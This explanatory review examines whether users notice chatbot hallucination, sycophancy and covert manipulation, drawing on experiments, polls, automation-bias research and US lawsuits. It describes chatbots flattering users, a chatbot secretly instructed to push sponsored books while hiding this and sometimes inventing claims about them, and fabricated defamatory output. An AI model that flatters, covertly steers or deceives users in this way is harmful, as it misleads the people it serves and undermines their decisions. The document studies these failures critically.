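# Do ordinary users recognize AI hallucination, sycophancy and manipulation? The human factors evidence

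## What it means for an AI failure to be obvious to a user

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece using patterns from an enormous body of writing. People ask them for facts, personal advice and, increasingly, help with shopping. A chatbot can present something false as fact (hallucination), agree with or flatter users when they haven't earned it (sycophancy), or steer them toward a hidden goal (manipulation). Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, investigate whether users recognize these failures and whether recognizing them helps.

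Under American product law, makers generally have to warn users of a product's dangers, but not of those that are "open and obvious", on the reasoning that ordinary users will see these for themselves. If hallucination, sycophancy and manipulation are obvious in that sense, a chatbot company may not have to warn users about them.

### What the user has to go on

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for research on school uniforms and attendance. The reply summarizes the findings of an article and gives its two authors, volume and page range in a real journal, but no such article exists. This is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact. Nothing on the screen distinguishes the invented reference from a real one, but the student could discover the error in a minute by searching the journal's index.

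Other hallucinations call for other kinds of checking. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers to three tasks. They chose the tasks so that participants would have to judge the answers by common sense, by a text in front of them, or by searching elsewhere. How easily users can spot a false statement therefore depends a good deal on what they already know and what information they have at hand.

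Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user even when this is unwarranted. One person asked whether they had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". The Decoder's news report *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reprints the exchange from the study *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

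Cheng and colleagues point out that users can't easily check an AI's approval of their conduct against any outside truth. An AI can also flatter a user while disagreeing with them, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies that they did what was right for them. Comparing the reply with how other people answer the same question would expose the flattery, but the user sees only one reply. The researchers made that comparison using 2,000 posts whose authors the Reddit community had voted to be in the wrong. On average, eleven AI models sided with the author in 51% of cases.

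*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides a clear example of manipulation. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalog, most of them with help from a chatbot that showed five titles at a time. The software picked one title in five at random as "sponsored". In one version of the experiment, the chatbot had hidden instructions to push the sponsored title and never reveal that it was doing so. Participants in that group saw five books, each with a description. The sponsored book's description was 67 words longer on average, and the other books' descriptions tended to include caveats.

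*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion in general, which can work through reasons that a person is able to weigh. On this definition, a recommendation is manipulative because of the system's instructions or training, which the user can't see in the conversation. A user can still sometimes recognize the bad advice. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot recommended a Paris hotel with a higher price and lower Google ratings than its neighbor, and linked both listings so that participants could check. Checking would show that the recommendation was poor, but not why the chatbot had made it.

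The categories overlap. An AI can use flattery to covertly sell a user something, and Salvi and colleagues found a few sales pitches that contained outright fabrications about the book.

### Knowing, noticing and resisting

The claim that users "know" about these failures could mean at least three things. General awareness is knowing that AI systems can err, flatter or steer users. Recognition in the moment is noticing that a particular answer or conversation is false, flattering or steering. Resistance means that the failure doesn't change the user's beliefs or choices.

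People can know about manipulative tactics in general and still miss them in a conversation, as an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues shows. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or brand favoritism, in ten of its 28 turns. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. Two groups had first read a briefing that defined all five tactics, so they knew what to look for more specifically than most users would. They still flagged only about a tenth of the manipulative messages on average, and the typical participant flagged none.

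Resistance can also improve without any visible gain in recognition. Another group got no briefing, but a cartoon watchdog on the screen barked and showed a short prompt whenever software detected a tactic. These participants followed the chatbot's steering 54% of the time, against 72% in the group with no help, but flagged barely more messages (4.3% against 3.7%). The flagging rate may understate recognition, since a person whom the watchdog has just alerted may see no point in flagging the same message. People can also recognize steering without resisting it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who correctly saw that an assistant was steering their purchases still often bought what it promoted.

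Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on older machines, which uses its own terms. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, which leads the user to repeat the aid's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the result as people failing to detect erroneous or unfair outputs because they rely too heavily on the system. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

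These last two are actions, which an observer can count. Liu and colleagues separate them from trust, an attitude that may or may not lead to action. The distinction matters because Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply shifted their judgment just as much. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust in a system matches the system's actual reliability. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten and a user believes that it is, the user's trust is perfectly calibrated, but the user may still not know which answers are wrong.

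### How researchers measure each one

Surveys measure general awareness. Before the book task, for instance, Salvi and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in AI recommendations and their concern about AI's influence on decisions. Researchers can put such questions to many people cheaply, but the questions are about AI in general, and a person can agree that chatbots make mistakes without ever having noticed a mistake.

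Researchers measure recognition in the moment by mixing bad answers with good ones and asking people to flag the bad ones. The hit rate is the share of bad answers a person flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good answers they flag. Both are necessary because a user who distrusts everything will flag every hallucination, but will also flag every good answer and learn nothing from the chatbot.

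Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first developed for the study of perception, combines the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A d′ of zero means the person flags good and bad answers equally often. A second measure, the criterion, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. It measures how much evidence a person wants before flagging an answer, and a positive value means the person is reluctant to flag. Three imaginary users illustrate the arithmetic.

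| User | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious of most answers | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |
| Moderately careful | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Flags only when fairly sure | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

On hits alone, the suspicious user ties with the careful one and beats the cautious one. On d′, the suspicious user has no ability to tell good from bad, while the other two are practically equal. (When a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, and researchers nudge the counts slightly before they calculate.)

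Research on false news uses the same scheme, often with the labels reversed, so that a "hit" is a true story judged true. The value of d′ is the same either way. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* distinguishes people who cannot tell true from false from people who accept claims too readily, and different factors affect the two problems. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants who judged headlines in a hurry were worse at separating true from false, but their overall readiness to call a headline true did not change. A warning could plausibly do the reverse, making people flag more headlines, both true and false, without improving their ability to tell them apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the framework to people whose job is to catch an AI system's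 inaccurate or unfair outputs.

Many chatbot experiments do not meet this standard. The main measure in *AI Watchdog* is a hit rate alone, which cannot show whether the few people who flagged messages were discerning or merely suspicious. Liu and colleagues measured whether the errors they planted remained in participants' finished work. This is a sensible measure of overreliance, but it does not separate recognizing an error from resisting it, since some participants hesitated over a false answer, questioned the chatbot about it and then accepted it anyway.

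Measuring resistance requires a control group, a comparable set of people who did not encounter the failure. In the book experiment, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored title when the chatbot was pushing it, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that only placed sponsored titles near the top. The difference of about 39 percentage points is the effect of the pushing. It is impossible to tell whether the chatbot changed any one buyer's choice, since some would have picked the same book anyway.

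The measured effect of flattery depends on what the control group receives. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with disapproving ones, after finding that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Their results therefore measure the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, which is probably larger than the difference between flattery and no advice. In *AI Watchdog*, participants accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, but no group received the same suggestions without it, so the figure cannot show how much the flattery contributed.

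When the outcome is a rating rather than a choice, researchers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between groups in standard deviations (written d or g). By convention, an effect of about 0.2 is small. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income for eight weeks moved them by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36. The larger effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, and the smaller one to about the 51st.

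Salvi and colleagues predicted that an upfront warning and a "Sponsored" label would reduce the chatbot's influence. They preregistered the study, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, which helps keep researchers from presenting a lucky result as the one they were looking for. The share of people choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. This does not prove that labels do nothing, because the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

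### Asking people afterwards

The simplest way to find out whether people noticed something is to ask them afterward. Salvi and colleagues asked people "Did you notice any bias", and those who answered yes then picked out the books that the system had seemed to favor.

The follow-up shows how a bare yes can overstate how many people noticed something. The question implies that there was something to notice, and some people will say yes for that reason. When users of the ordinary search page reported bias, only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In the group whose chatbot actively pushed titles, the figure was 80.1%, so the participants who reported bias had mostly seen something real. But only 22.3% of that group reported any bias.

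A "no" can be just as misleading, because people may forget, dislike admitting that a machine led them along, or lack a word for what they felt. One participant in a pilot study by Smith and colleagues sensed a push from the chatbot "but I didn't know how", and we can't tell how that person would have answered a yes-or-no question. People may also interpret the question differently from how researchers intended. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, even participants who had read a warning and seen "Sponsored" labels throughout identified the promoted books with only 35.1% accuracy, but this figure counts everyone who reported no bias as zero. The researchers suspect that some of these people saw the labels but did not think of sponsorship as "bias".

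Having participants flag messages during the conversation avoids relying on their memory, but they can infer from the flag button that there may be something to flag. Flagging during the conversation and questions afterwards can give quite different results for the same people. In *AI Watchdog*, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, but when Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked afterwards how present such tactics had been, the average answers in the five groups were between 3.1 and 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Those answers could reflect a vague unease not tied to any one message, or they could be what people choose when they have no idea.

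## Three views on whether users can see these failures

Much of the argument over these failures takes place in lawsuits and Congress. In one lawsuit, OpenAI cited its warnings about errors in its defense. Some people suing AI companies reply that users can't see the failures while using the product. Other critics think noticing hardly matters, because people can recognize flattery or steering and still go along with it. They want legal scrutiny of how the system behaves. Many critics make both arguments, and one U.S. Senate bill is compatible with all three positions.

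### Users know enough

A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl already knew that AI systems hallucinate and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. He also recognized the problem in the moment, because he found the accusation fishy and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

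Gibson Dunn, which defended OpenAI, writes that the company "meticulously warns users of the risks of hallucination" and that the conversation was "rife with red flags to any reasonable user". The ABA Journal reports that an expert witness for OpenAI also pointed to contradictions in the output. The judge ruled for OpenAI. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes her observation that the company repeatedly warns users "that ChatGPT can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information". Some of the red flags were more specific, as ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it and that it had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed.

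However, Riehl sat on the foundation's board, so he was more likely than a stranger to find an accusation about its money odd. The case also depended on how a reasonable reader in his position would understand the output, which is a narrower question than whether ordinary users need a warning.

OpenAI has made a related argument from its terms of use. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued the company. Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI attributed the injuries to Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. The company cited terms that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent, and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or bypass its safeguards. It also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times,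 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Terms of use can shift responsibility to people who have never read them, so they are weak evidence of what users know.

A broader argument is that adults often hear unreliable advice from salespeople, relatives and newspapers, and discount it without needing a label on every sentence. British survey data fit this argument. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding…*, 14% of Britons rated chatbots at six or more out of ten as a source of facts, compared with 13% for tabloid newspapers and 46% for television news.

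People can often tell when praise is overdone, and some may want a supportive listener anyway. One reader commented on a blog post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier that a good conversation partner should be like an AI that agrees and supports. On this view, users recognize that the AI is being agreeable and have chosen it for that reason.

### What people tell pollsters

The easiest part of this view to check is whether users know that AI can make mistakes. The table shows four American results from 2026. They come from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); a survey by the polling company YouGov (2026); a survey by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute; and the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

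| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 adults | How much of the time they "can trust the information generated by AI" | Almost all or most of the time 21%, only some of the time 49%, hardly ever 27% |
| YouGov, March–April | 1,099 adult citizens | How much they trust AI to "provide accurate information" | A great deal or a fair amount 47%, not much or not at all 45% |
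| AP-NORC, July–August | 1,036 adults | Their confidence that what they get from AI chatbots or search results is "reliable and factual" | Not very or not at all confident 49% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | 2,502 adults who don't use chatbots | "I don't trust them to give accurate information" as a reason for not using them | Major reason 45%, minor reason 30%, not a reason 23% |

Doubt about AI's accuracy is clearly common, but estimates of how common depend on the question. Quinnipiac and YouGov finished their interviews ten days apart, yet one found that 21% of people trusted AI's information and the other found 47%. Some of the gap may come from differences in who answered, but the wording probably matters a lot. Someone who thinks chatbots are usually right but would never rely on one for a drug dose could naturally answer "only some of the time." Answers to questions about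 AI in general are even harder to interpret. In a February poll with The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, which could reflect worries about jobs as much as worries about false answers.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,562 adults, 75% trusted AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. The figure was 76% in 2026. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, called the 2025 result reassuring, a sign of "a healthy amount of skepticism". A year later, his colleague Chetan Jaiswal was more struck that trust was low even though 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about.

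People who don't use chatbots are often the most skeptical of them. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 43% of those who used AI tools "very often" trusted the information most or almost all of the time, compared with 11% of those who never used them. YouGov found the same pattern in Britain, where 43% of people who looked up facts with AI every day rated chatbots at least six out of ten, compared with 3% of those who had never used AI. National averages therefore overstate how skeptical the typical heavy user is. Heavy users could still be better calibrated, if they trust chatbots more because the answers they get are mostly right.

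In a Pew survey from August 2026, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they encountered inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up*). But only 29% of chatbot news users found it easy to tell what was true, while 36% found it difficult and 34% were unsure, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (December 8, 2026). Among Britons who used AI for finding facts, 23% told YouGov that they met hallucinations very or fairly often, and 17% said they had never noticed one. Those 17% may have asked easy questions of a good system or missed every error, and the survey doesn't show which.

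These questions are nearly all about accuracy. The closest to steering is in YouGov's spring survey, in which 32% of Americans trusted AI to "make unbiased decisions" and 56% did not. People who think AI is biased may have politics or hiring in mind, though, rather than a chatbot steering them toward a product. The polls therefore support the claim that users know about errors, but provide very little evidence on whether they know about flattery or covert steering.

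### The failures are hidden in use

A user can know that some answers are wrong without knowing which ones. This is the main argument for the opposing view, and several people suing OpenAI have made versions of it.

One of them is Vandana Joshi, who sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University. She mainly alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, but she also lists more ordinary hazards. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) summarizes these as including fabricated outputs that "appear authoritative", false citations, and content presented in a way that leads people to rely on it for important decisions. The summary describes the hazards as "obvious, latent, and inherent". Joshi's lawyers may mean that the hazards were obvious to OpenAI and latent for everyone else, but calling them obvious fits awkwardly with the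 claim that the company failed to warn.

Errors in medical advice can be hard for users to notice because people usually ask about symptoms they can't diagnose themselves. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT-4o "repeatedly and insistently misdiagnosed" a user named Scott without adequate warnings, and in many instances without telling him to seek urgent care. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of American chatbot users turn to chatbots for medical advice.

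Other plaintiffs say the chatbot's manner conceals its limits. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, allege that ChatGPT's humanlike design hid what it could not do and encouraged him to substitute it for human support. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they also allege that adequate warnings "would have introduced skepticism". It is hard to prove how a warning would have affected any one person.

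The clearest support from researchers concerns flattery. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, Schneier cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that participants perceived flattering and objective replies as equally "neutral". In one of the study's examples, a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The reply contains no gushing praise, and a user could easily mistake its measured tone for balance.

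Users also rarely find out later that a chatbot misled them. Riehl could check the accusation against what the foundation knew, but a user who sees only one reply or set of recommendations usually has nothing to compare it with. If people judge chatbots by the failures they have caught, they will underestimate how often chatbots fail. YouGov's British data are at least consistent with this. Among people who used AI to find facts, 21% of those who often met hallucinations rated chatbots at least six out of ten, compared with 35% of those who met them infrequently or never.

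A danger can also be hidden from the person who would act on a warning. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. Rinkerman quotes her allegation that she would have kept him off the app if she had known of its dangers. Parents usually see none of the conversation, so they may miss even a failure that is obvious on the screen. As Rinkerman describes them, Character.AI's core arguments for dismissal were that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, as it does films and video games, and that product law doesn't cover it. These arguments did not depend on the dangers being obvious.

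### Noticing is the wrong test

A third group of critics worries that people can see flattery clearly and still be moved by it. A commenter under Schneier's post, who claimed to have spent much of their life studying this kind of behavior and to know how the AI worked, wrote, "Even I have found myself seduced by AI mirroring", and added that they wanted to believe the lie. That is only one anonymous anecdote. The shoppers mentioned earlier who saw that an assistant was steering them, and often bought what it promoted anyway, are a less anecdotal example.

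If that is common, teaching users to notice will not make them safe. Schneier holds the companies responsible and says of sycophancy that "it's a design decision". The market may not correct it either. In the conclusion that Schneier quotes, Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have had little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it and it drives engagement.

The argument works less well for hallucinations. A company can choose not to give its chatbot secret sales instructions, but it can't prevent every error. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others". The judge answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake, and cited an expert's opinion that OpenAI leads the industry in trying to reduce errors. Even someone who wants safety to come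 from the system's behavior has to say how many errors are acceptable and what users should be told about those that remain.

Some legislators have taken up the argument about design. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, and Durbin said it would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to the announcement from Senator Hawley's office. In their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*, the sponsors criticize companies that treat safety as secondary to getting a product out quickly. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee that September.

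Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for failing to warn about a risk that is "open and obvious" to the user, judged by the characteristics and common knowledge of an ordinary user. For users under 18, the law would presume that a risk is not obvious. The exemption covers only claims about warnings, so an injured person could still sue over the design. They would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". A company could lose such a case even if it persuaded the court that every adult knows chatbots flatter people, because it could have built one that flattered less.

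Another Senate proposal would go further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a "chatbot duty of care" whose violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under federal consumer law.

### Where the views part

Users may notice some of these failures more reliably than others. Even if OpenAI is right that users catch fabricated facts, they may still miss flattery or hidden sales instructions. Researchers therefore need to measure hit rates and false alarm rates separately for each failure.

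People who think users know enough also tend to assume that users who notice a failure will discount it. Researchers could test this by alerting a random half of steered users to the steering and comparing both halves with users who weren't steered. If the alerted users still choose the promoted product much more often than the unsteered users, noticing has not protected them. Comparing people who happened to notice with people who didn't would be less informative, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

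Warnings create problems for both sides' arguments in court. OpenAI relied on its disclaimers in the Walters case, but if the danger of false answers is obvious, the disclaimers should add little to what users know. Shamblin's parents say that the dangers were hidden and that a warning would have made their son skeptical, but a general notice doesn't identify which message a user should doubt. Advocates of safer design rely less on claims about warnings, although their case would be weaker if a simple warning worked well.

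The answer may be different for minors. OpenAI's requirement of parental consent is of little use unless parents understand the risks, and Garcia says she did not. Familiarity with AI also doesn't necessarily make young people more cautious. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 64% of adults born between 1997 and 2008 felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers. The younger group was also more likely to trust its information most or almost all of the time, by 26% to 15%. The poll covered only adults, though, and 14-year-olds may differ from them.

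## What research on automation and advice shows about reliance

People who know that a machine makes mistakes still repeat many of those mistakes. Psychologists found this in the 1990s with simulated aircraft instruments, and experiments with chatbots in 2025 and 2026 had similar results. The older research also covers the opposite error, rejecting a machine that would have helped.

### Errors of omission and commission

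*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Such a computer can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the computer fails to report a problem and the user misses it too. In a commission error, the user follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

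*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Each of 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

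Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and for another six it gave a direction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it, who had to watch for everything themselves, missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

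On average, these students estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. Although they trusted it too little overall, they still relied on it when it was wrong instead of checking the right gauge at the right time.

The aid helped the students overall. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. A busy person who leaves the gauges to a fairly reliable aid may therefore be making a reasonable trade-off, although according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the 1999 findings should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Omissions are easier to defend this way than commissions, because when the aid gave a wrong direction, the correct information was on the same screen and the students knew which source to believe.

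### Whether training or expertise helps

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the existing research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In this literature, "complacency" means monitoring an automated system too little to catch its failures. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people whose only task was to watch the automation caught nearly all of its failures. Those who also had other tasks missed many, especially if the automation had been consistently reliable.

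The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. However, when Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt taught people about automation bias in a follow-up published in 2000, commission errors fell but omission errors did not. Perhaps this is because people have nothing to check when a direction is missing, as they do when it is wrong. A chatbot can make this kind of omission, for instance by discussing a symptom sensibly without mentioning that the person should see a doctor today.

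Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful to begin with.

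### What calibrated trust requires

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They argue that good trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the machine's abilities, and that it also needs resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the machine's capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

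Suppose a chatbot is right 98% of the time about capital cities and 62% of the time about legal citations, and a user asks equal numbers of both. If the user expects 80% of all answers to be right, their trust is calibrated on average, but they will waste time checking capitals and accept too many false citations.

Lee and See also say that trust can rest on how well a machine performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Chatbot users have limited access to all three. They learn about performance only when they discover which answers were wrong, and few of them know how a language model produces a reply. In the sponsored-book experiment, the chatbot's purpose was in hidden instructions. Users may rely instead on a general impression that the chatbot is intelligent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Colombatto, Birch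 and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice. The study doesn't establish that this impression caused them to accept it.

### How much weight people give to advice

Research on advice measures reliance more finely than a count of errors can. In a typical experiment, a person estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the person moved toward the adviser, as a share of the distance between them:

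weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, receives the advice 80 and settles on 70, the weight is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they settled halfway between their first guess and the advice, and 1 means they adopted the advice completely.

The measure doesn't show whether the person was right to change their estimate. In the example, the advice cut the person's error from 35 to 5 if the correct answer is 75, but doubled it from 10 to 20 if the correct answer is 50. Researchers therefore need to vary the quality of the advice and see whether people give good advice more weight than bad. When the adviser is another person, people usually give the advice less than half the weight, even if the adviser is as well informed as they are. Psychologists often explain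 this by saying that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. All participants then chose whether to bet on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model forecast were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

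Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, gave people identical advice and varied only its supposed source. Participants estimated things like a person's weight from a photograph or the popularity of a song, and they usually relied more on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

Much of the difference comes from whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had watched the algorithm err, while people who hadn't seen it perform were much more willing to use it. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments generally got no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. The alternative also matters, since the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People seem to start with fairly high expectations of algorithms and lower them sharply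 after seeing an error.

If this is right, a chatbot user who never discovers that a reference was invented has no more reason for aversion than the participants who saw no feedback.

### Deferring to a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested reliance on a chatbot in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

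In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. Two-thirds of them could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window beside the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore it, and they consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

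The second of these figures exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given those wrong answers anyway. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 31.5% of the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong and 71.0% of those on which it was set to be right. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, includes puzzles for which participants never opened the chat window. If an unopened chatbot has no effect, wrong advice lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points when people asked for it.

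Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident, so they evidently did not notice its poor performance during the task.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own judgment. But the experiments did not record how people reached their answers, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing looks the same in the data as someone who copied the answer. Participants may also have had good reason to expect ChatGPT to solve short puzzles, and Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a system that usually does better can be sensible. Either way, people did not recognize most of the wrong answers.

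In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made them worse at solving puzzles by themselves, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%), so haste doesn't explain the result. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice. About a third of the participants used the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether it was set to give right or wrong answers.

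### What rewards and feedback changed

The third experiment gave half of its 450 participants a reason to be careful and a way to discover the chatbot's errors. They earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Every participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

| Result | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
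|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was right | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. If a rejection counts as a flag, these rows give the hit rate and the false alarm rate. From them, d′, which measures how well people separate right answers from wrong ones, rises from about 0.3 to about 1.2. People therefore became much better at telling the two apart and did not just grow more suspicious. This differs from the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, perhaps because people can check a puzzle by thinking harder, whereas with a forecast they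 can only decide how far to trust the source.

Even so, people with rewards and feedback accepted more than half of the wrong answers. There is also no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm from a faulty chatbot. Without rewards, people did about 12 points worse when the chatbot was set to be wrong than they did unaided. With rewards and feedback, they did about 19 points worse. The increase could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle unaided. Rewards and feedback made people better at solving puzzles generally, but they still did worse with the faulty chatbot than they did unaided.

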